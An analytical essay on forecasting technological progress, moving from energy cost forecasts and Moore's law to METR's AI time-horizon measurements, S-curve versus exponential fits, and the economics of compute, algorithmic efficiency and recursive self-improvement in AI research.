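Energy researchers often forecast costs by asking specialists for a best guess and a range, a method called expert elicitation. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with those of four simple models, some based on Moore's law and some on Wright's. They studied six energy technologies for which both expert forecasts and later costs were available.

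The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by a climate research centre that took part in the study, adds that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But in five of the six cases, both methods predicted higher costs than actually occurred. Government policy had advanced several of these technologies at once, faster than either their history or the experts suggested. The researchers warn against concluding that models always outperform experts, since they had only six related technologies and no forecast longer than ten years.

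For example, experts overestimated the future cost of wind power. When Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, reviewed its 2015 survey of wind specialists, it found that costs had fallen below even the low estimates that the specialists had given a 10% chance. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that such overconfidence is common in expert forecasts of technology. Forecasters are aware of past errors, but Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) report in *Clean technology cost projections* that many published cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high.

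Experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Experts seem to have expected moderate cost declines for nuclear, wind and solar power alike, which was too optimistic for nuclear and too pessimistic for wind and solar.

### Two trends that lasted

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly the pace of one every two years in Moore's revised forecast. Part of the increase came from making chips larger. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, doubled about every 2.7 years. For much of that time, the cost per transistor fell faster than the number of transistors per chip rose, halving about every 17 months over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's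 data.

The trend started far from any physical limit. The smallest features on the 1971 chip were tens of thousands of atoms wide. As each method of making transistors smaller reached its limit, manufacturers had another one ready. They first used shorter wavelengths of light, then stood transistors upright, then printed with extreme ultraviolet light. Each change cost more than the last, but sales of computers, phones and data centres grew enough to pay for it.

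A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price halved about every five years as solar power spread from satellites to rooftops and power stations. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) attributes most of the fall to better module design, automation and larger factories. Germany and other early adopters paid the high initial prices, and later buyers everywhere benefited.

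The solar forecasts that flattened too early were forecasts of deployment, not cost. For years, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual outlook showed yearly installations levelling off, but they kept rising. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy models in general have underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost. Even the agency's optimistic 2014 scenario had solar panels supplying only 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier edition. They supplied about 7% in 2024, so their share would need to slightly more than double to reach 16%.

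But the exponential forecast was wrong too. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and Farmer and Lafond calculated that at this rate it would supply 20% of all the world's energy, not just electricity, by 2027. They offered this as an illustration rather than a prediction. At that rate, solar would have supplied about 8% of all energy in 2024. The actual share was nearer 3%, given that generating electricity takes about 40% of the world's energy. Growth had slowed to less than 30% a year, which was still much faster than the agency had forecast. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend.

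### Three that ended or never began

The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965, doubling roughly every nine years. Better piston engines sustained the trend until jet engines replaced them in the 1940s. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976.

Flying faster became expensive because air heats a fast aircraft so much that the SR-71 needed a body made mostly of titanium. Yet the record stopped well short of the speeds engineers could reach. The X-15, a rocket plane, had reached 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it didn't count because it started from under the wing of a bomber. Satellites took over much of the spying, and passengers weren't willing to pay for such speeds. A forecaster could also have seen in 1965 that the trend had to end fairly soon, because three more doublings would have taken the record close to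 the speed of an orbiting satellite by the mid-1990s.

The clock speed of the fastest desktop chips, meaning the number of cycles they run through each second, rose from 5 million in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. By 2024 it had reached only about 6 billion, whereas the old trend would have given more than 600 billion. The number of transistors on these chips kept doubling after 2004.

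For decades, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre. This ended in the early 2000s because at still lower voltages transistors leaked current even when switched off, so faster chips ran hotter. Manufacturers instead used their extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be split up. Some engineers had expected the heat problem, including Patrick Gelsinger of Intel, who warned in 2001 that chips on the existing path would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel nevertheless kept planning for much faster chips until it cancelled a 4-gigahertz model in 2004.

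Nuclear power became more expensive, although people had expected its cost to fall. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, and the inflation-adjusted cost of electricity from new US plants later doubled or tripled. Stricter safety requirements account for some of the increase. Atouife and Jenkins describe rising costs as the worldwide pattern, but cite South Korea as evidence that a country can do better.

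### What separated the successes from the failures?

Manufacturers make enormous numbers of nearly identical solar modules and transistors. The world added 452 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, or about 900 million modules at around 500 watts each, and a factory can try an improvement on next week's batch. By contrast, the world has built fewer than a thousand nuclear reactors for electricity, and each takes years to complete.

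Mueller and colleagues interviewed 51 specialists to find out why geothermal costs had risen. They said that developers used up the best sites first, rules differ from place to place, and every underground reservoir needs its own design. Much of the skill also belongs to particular drilling crews, who need about two years to work well together and can't easily pass on what they know. In the United States, where many plants were close together, costs did fall by 18% per doubling of capacity, so experience may accumulate locally even when it doesn't globally. Solar power shows a similar difference between global and local progress. Modules got cheap everywhere, but installing them on a roof still costs much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

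Growing demand, which faster aircraft lacked, also sustains the other conditions because it funds the next printing method or factory. Technologies sold in small units attract buyers more easily. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread faster than large power plants because each purchase risks less money.

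Physical limits are the easiest thing for a forecaster to know beforehand. Coal-fired power stations turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond point out that even if efficiency somehow doubled, the saving would only match the cost reduction that solar modules achieve in about seven and a half years. Chip designers, at least, could also see the heat problem a few years ahead. But limits are a reliable guide only when no other method can get around them, and forecasters have often announced the end of Moore's law too early because they couldn't foresee the next way of printing transistors.

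Complexity and the need for custom designs are also visible early on. Mueller and colleagues used expert ratings of these traits to assess two new kinds of geothermal plant with little cost history, and concluded that neither is likely to get cheaper as fast as solar or wind power did. The International Energy Agency's 2024 report, which relied on expert forecasts, projects that geothermal costs will fall by as much as 80% by 2035. Actual costs will help show which method predicted better. Researchers identified the traits that matter by studying technologies whose outcomes they already knew, and a handful of famous cases can easily suggest a pattern that doesn't hold more widely.

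Demand is the hardest condition to foresee, since it can depend on a subsidy law or on a rival technology that doesn't exist yet. Past sales growth is a poor guide to future demand. Nuclear power spread about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind power have in recent decades, but a forecast extending that growth beyond 1980 would have been badly wrong. The fact that nuclear power's costs weren't falling was a better warning.

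## Can the data show whether AI progress will stay exponential?

Farmer and Lafond could test their method on decades of cost records. METR's time horizons begin with GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, and the faster growth that many recent forecasts extend began only around 2024. Time horizons are also measured with far less certainty than prices.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The original study had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. METR uses estimates for some tasks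 because it has no reliable human times for them, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the right-hand side is zero when t equals h, which makes p one half.

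The same curve gives the time horizon at other success rates. For 80%, p / (1 − p) is 4, so the horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR scored in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The gap is 3.4 doublings, well above the two that the half-life calculation predicts. It implies a β of about 0.58, which would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That last figure is not reliable, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure success rates that high. But a model's 50% horizon is clearly a poor guide to what it can do dependably.

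Finally, METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons. In the original study, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the first five scores in this table.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | released 2022 | 30 seconds |
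| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | scored May 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, though only six models supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later results. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). The commentary puts the doubling time for the newer models at about three and a half months.

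In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The fix lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace.

The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its horizon could be just beyond them or far beyond. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Based on the scores of o1 and Opus 4.6 alone, fourteen months apart, the doubling time is 3.4 months. It would be 4.8 months if Opus 4.6's horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 2.1 months if it were at the top. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 may have been a statistical artefact. By May, METR was warning that any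 measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, therefore added tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for the best models. So growth on this measure has stayed exponential and, if anything, has sped up since the original study.

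### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Far below its ceiling, an S-curve grows at almost the same rate as an exponential, and its level is just as hard to tell apart. If E is the value that the pure exponential would have reached and K is the ceiling, the S-curve's value is approximately

E / (1 + E/K)

which makes the shortfall, as a percentage of E, equal to the share of the ceiling reached so far.

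| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the exponential | Shortfall below the exponential | Doubling times since the 1% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50%, or one doubling | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 90%, or 3.3 doublings | 9.8 |

Even at its inflection point, the S-curve is only one doubling below the exponential, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is almost four doublings wide. An analyst who refits a straight line to include the latest points will see an even smaller shortfall, because those points also flatten the line.

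Suppose the best models now have a horizon of 40 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours. They would be at 4% of the ceiling and about a week behind the exponential trend. With a ceiling of 100,000 hours, they would be less than two hours behind. No plausible improvement in METR's tests would let researchers distinguish between these two cases today. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would climb from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in less than a year, so evidence of a slowdown might come late.

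METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its series. The first is that growth shows no sign of slowing, which is evidence against a nearby ceiling but not a distant one. The second is that the data cover only the left side of the curve, so small differences in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is stronger, and it applies to optimists too. When a new model scores above a proposed ceiling, that ceiling is ruled out, but a higher one remains possible.

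### The S-curve that bent in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimises the squared error in the horizons' logarithms.

A fit to raw horizons depends almost entirely on the newest models, because it measures errors in minutes. Putting GPT-3.5's horizon at five minutes instead of 30 seconds is a tenfold error, but it is only 4.5 minutes. A 3% error on GPT-5's three-hour horizon is 5.4 minutes, so it affects the fit more. Eight of the fifteen models came out between September 2024 and November 2025. Over such a short period, a steep exponential can easily look like a straight line, as does the middle of an S-curve.

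Logarithms suit these data better than raw hours because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An uncertainty of half an hour would be small relative to Opus 4.6's horizon but far longer than GPT-3.5's entire horizon. Raw hours may still be worth looking at, since an employer cares more about the difference between a day and a week than between one second and seven seconds.

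The S-curve's mean squared error on raw horizons was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted its exponential to a different target. They also had too few models to hold any back for testing, so they judged each curve on the same data used to fit it.

Their second model has a more interesting idea behind it. It splits capability into two parts:

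horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the capability a model gets from its size, its training data and ordinary fine-tuning. "Reasoning" is the capability it gets from being trained to work through problems step by step before answering. This training began with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, so reasoning is zero for earlier models. Each part follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. On this account, base capability levelled off as larger models became too expensive, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the total growing. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning. The horizon then flattens unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

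The argument depends on multiplication. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version in which k S-curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, are multiplied together. While all the curves are still far below their ceilings, their product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. As each curve levels off, it stops contributing to growth, so the growth rate falls in steps from k towards zero. On a logarithmic chart, the product could look fairly straight for a long time before it flattens.

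The theorem explains how a plateau might follow exponential growth, but it describes growth that only ever slows down, and METR's series sped up around 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that acceleration because it adds the effect of reasoning partway through, which the theorem does not.

Later models overtook both forecasts. METR's scores at the time were about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The level at the June inflection point was therefore around two hours, and the implied ceiling, twice that, was around four. METR published a score of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 nearly seven weeks before the preprint appeared in February 2026, but the analysis used data only up to November. Opus 4.6 followed within days of the preprint, and even the low end of its interval is above four hours.

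The two-part model did better because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026. But that exponential was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's score, it would have reached about seven hours by July, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May. A forecaster who extended the exponential in 2025 would have underestimated progress, though by much less than one who expected a plateau.

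The dates Ge and colleagues gave were wrong. But the data alone still can't rule out a plateau in the near future, as they also claimed, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the new scores too.

### Is seven years a good guide to the next two?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the missed inflection point to argue that anyone who expects the trend to stop should either explain what will stop it, with numbers for things like data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, or fall back on Lindy's law. His estimate of a 22% chance of a break within two years assumes only that we are observing the trend at a random point in its duration.

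The trend is now seven years old. If we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within two years only if its total lifetime is less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of its life must already have passed. The chance of that is 2/9, or about 22%.

Alexander illustrates the rule with geysers. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, according to a sign beside it, the formula gives an 86% chance (60/70) of an eruption within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. Both answers seem sensible for a visitor who happened to walk past and knows nothing else about geysers.

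People tend to write about AI trends that have already lasted a while, so they don't observe them at a random moment. METR published its chart in March 2025, when the trend was six years old, and would hardly have drawn one if the trend had ended in 2021. If observers appear only after six years, the moment is random only within the period people have been watching. By early 2026 that period was about one year long, and the same reasoning gives a 67% chance of a break within two years. That is too high, because the calculation leaves out the six years the trend lasted before anyone noticed it. On these assumptions, a fair estimate would lie between 67% and the earlier figure.

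The starting date is also debatable. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the doubling time fell from seven months to about four in 2024, the current trend is two years old in 2026 and has a 50% chance of changing again by 2028. The next change could also be a speedup. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

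The rule gives anything from 22% to 67%, depending on what one thinks the trend is and how one came to be looking at it. That range is too wide to support a two-year forecast. But the rule does make it hard to defend the claim that progress will stop this year without giving a reason, and Alexander's main complaint was about such unsupported claims.

### The trillion-pound baby

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies to people on social media who extended METR's line after Mythos Preview's score came out. He accuses them of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody concludes that it will keep doubling at that rate. If a 7.5-pound baby did, it would weigh over a trillion pounds at age twelve.

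Nobody expects a baby's weight to keep doubling, because everybody has seen adults. We have no example of fully developed AI, so the comparison shows that the doubling must end but not when. A horizon of one working week might come early in AI's growth or near the end of it.

Marcus's list of possible limits is more useful. Energy or chips could run short. Companies may have tuned their models for the kind of software work in the tests. Recent methods may also depend on answers that a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics, in which case progress would be slower on less formal problems.

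There is some evidence for the last of these. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Automatic checking makes it easy to reward a model for right answers in these fields during training, so one would expect the fastest progress there. The paper found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

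For its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Two ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

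Marcus also objects that 50% is a low bar. In reply to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, he points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room at 80% success, and more at 95%. He is right, and METR could keep measuring progress at 80% for a while after the 50% horizon becomes too long for its tasks to measure. The 80% horizons are much shorter, but METR finds that they follow a very similar trend to the 50% horizons, so his point doesn't show that growth is slower at 80%.

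### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the unit used to measure it. The table below uses METR's logistic formula to show how often each model in a steadily improving series would complete a task that takes a person eight hours, assuming that success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.5.

| 50% time horizon | Doublings so far | Success at an eight-hour task |
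|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 0 | 8% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 23% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 9 | 77% |
| 512 hours | 12 | 92% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the first grows exponentially, the second grows linearly and the third is an S-curve. Someone who tests the models only on eight-hour tasks will see progress slow after the third row, while anyone who keeps looking for longer tasks will see no change of pace.

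Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that stay the same size across its scale, as degrees Celsius do. Nobody has shown that going from one minute to two is as much improvement as going from one week to two, or that a point on a benchmark is worth the same at 20% as at 90%. The scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so on Lewis's view they can't settle whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

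Two measures of AI progress can differ widely over the same period. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before any further training for reasoning or particular tasks. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, despite being almost three years apart. A forecaster who had only this measure would have seen almost no change, while the time horizon rose about ninetyfold, from four minutes to around six hours. The text measure leaves out the later stages of training, where OpenAI made most of its progress in those years, and Zvi doesn't consider it complete on its own.

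METR has also tried measuring AI ability in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which measured how much six models could speed up the training of a small language model. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although its time horizon was already about three hours. A doubling time can't be calculated from zero, so it is too early to fit an exponential curve to this measure.

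The choice of unit affects which continuation of the trend looks natural, though not the date when a model first completes a particular week-long task. A straight line through the horizons in hours implies a very different date for that task than a straight line through their logarithms. Choosing between the two lines requires an argument about how AI improves, not just a neat chart.

### What does a one-week horizon mean for actual work?

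METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it times start without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is up to tenfold.

If experts were ten times faster at every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long. Reaching a given horizon would take 3.3 more doublings, or another year at the current pace, but the doubling time would stay the same. However, knowing a project probably speeds up a month's work by a larger factor than a five-minute fix. If so, METR overstates the length of long tasks by a larger factor than that of short ones, and the true doubling time is longer than the chart shows.

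Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes the chart more harshly, drawing partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small sample of people, biased towards its own peers. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model with a one-minute horizon clearly couldn't replace them, but it is fair to ask for evidence from outside the test.

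METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential trends in these fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An AI system could therefore have a one-week horizon in software and a horizon of minutes in another field.

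The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents succeeded more often at the longer tasks than they had at the shorter ones in March. The task length they could handle at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least matching the pace of METR's original trend. But the best models succeed half the time on METR's tasks of about a working week, while on OpenAI's tasks the agents still succeeded less than half the time at two to four hours. The agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code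 for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam looks at 80% success instead. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he finds horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates, which he derives from a general index of AI capability, are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict. But four months is a short period, and he says his adjustment is uncertain.

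The 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work is five doublings. If performance on both doubles every 3.6 months, real work stays about 18 months behind, which delays every forecast by the same amount. If real work instead doubles every seven months, the gap roughly triples each year. Agents need 7.2 doublings to go from 16-minute tasks to week-long research tasks at an 80% success rate. That would take a little over two years at the benchmark's pace and more than four years at the slower one.

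## What drives AI progress, and could AI research speed itself up?

Whether AI keeps to either pace depends largely on how much compute (how many calculations) companies use to train each generation of models, and on how much ability their methods get out of each calculation. Both have grown exponentially, though nobody knows the rates precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published estimates.

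| Input | Growth per year | Why the figure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | 4 to 5 times since 2010 | Little data on models since 2024 |
| World computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times | Includes chips that serve customers |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times, 2023 to 2025 | Counts all employees, not just researchers |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3 times | Varies widely between companies |
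| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times, but estimates run from 1.5 to 10 | Researchers have to infer it |

On these figures, the compute used in a training run has grown faster than the world's stock of chips. That can continue only if the largest runs take a growing share of the chips or last longer.

Spending on AI research is harder to track, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no public figures that follow it over time. They cite one estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model, and another that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other runs that never became part of a product.

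Electricity use grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more calculations per watt, but data centres still need a great deal of power. They also face local opposition, which ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain input. If it triples in a year, a model of a given ability needs only a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Researchers measure it indirectly. They estimate how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods, so any error in the compute figures also affects the efficiency estimate. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole training process, one estimate is a factor of 3.5 a year and another is 10. Another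 study found that pre-training efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest.

### Why steady gains take ever more compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues described in December 2025, puts models that took different tests on a common scale. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles, and this has held roughly over many orders of magnitude. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If a company instead added the same amount of compute every year, going from one unit to two would raise the score by 4.5 points, but going from ten to eleven would raise it by only 0.6.

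In other fields, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has also taken ever more research effort, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency helps a model as much as tripling its compute. On that assumption, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the two together should add about 17 points a year to the index, nearly 10 of them from compute. If compute stopped growing, the index would rise only about 7 points a year. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would then double every nine or ten, if it kept rising in step with the index. The real slowdown would probably be worse, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

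### When spending can no longer multiply

A budget of $100 billion a year that tripled annually would exceed the output of the world economy in less than seven years. Spending growth would have to slow long before then, when investors and customers stopped paying for further increases. Cunningham and colleagues list the risk that AI companies "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration.

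Some companies have already committed to spending on the assumption that their revenue will keep multiplying. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 25 years of revenue. They run over several years, and revenue has been growing very quickly. Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, but he expects that it has since picked up.

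Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow noticeably from 2027. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since an S-curve doesn't visibly flatten either when it is far below its ceiling.

A better reply is that more capable models earn more, and the revenue buys chips for the next generation. This loop can raise a single company's spending for years without noticeably affecting the economy as a whole. But to keep it going, the company has to find new customers or take over more of its existing customers' work. Once those opportunities run out, its growth depends on growth in the whole economy.

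The other way to avoid a slowdown is to find better methods faster. If AI systems can do that work, more capable AI could offset a shortage of chips, or even speed up progress without more chips.

### The research feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that this argument leaves open how much further a system would improve by applying its intelligence to AI research.

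Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. (This is not the r in Ord's growth equation.) Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that nothing else limits it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But to double efficiency again, cumulative effort has to double 1/r times, which multiplies it by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

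time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 2, cumulative effort must grow 1.41-fold for each doubling. Research goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must grow fourfold, so even with the same speedup, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Resulting curve |
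|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Hyperbolic |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | Linear |

At r = 2, the formula reaches infinity after about 41 months. At r = 0.5, efficiency grows by the same amount every year. In general, the exponent in Ord's equation equals 2 − 1/r, so growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1 and slower when it is below.

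Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion, contrary to Good's argument. At r = 0.5, a company that replaced every researcher with AI would probably get a one-off jump in progress if the AI systems did more research than the staff they replaced, but progress would then fade.

The value of r can also change. Researchers may use up the easy improvements, so a loop that starts at r = 2 could speed up for a while and then slow down. The loop also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity, because a better model can't speed up research until a company has trained and deployed it.

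### What is r?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This estimate falls exactly on the line between acceleration and fading, so even small errors matter. With the same figure for research effort, the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth gives an r of about 2.1, and the 1.5-fold estimate for small models gives about 0.4. The published figures are therefore compatible both with doublings that shorten about as they do at r = 2 and with doublings that lengthen faster than at r = 0.5.

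The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Effort includes human researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, compute for running AI agents that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on agents, and left growth in that spending out of the estimate because it was probably small when researchers measured efficiency. Since then, OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the roughly six months to July 2026. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold while efficiency grows as before, r is below 1.

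All of these estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research. AI systems doing research might have different strengths, or run out of ideas sooner.

### Do experiments need scarce compute?

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would produce far more ideas than they could test. If thinking and experiments are complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other, compute would limit how much AI research could speed itself up, however capable the researchers became.

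If researchers and compute are substitutes, researchers with little compute can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how AI companies' use of researchers and compute varied with their relative prices. A company that readily switches to whichever is cheaper is treating them as substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and compute, though they concede this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

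Training runs could limit progress as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in efficiency helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

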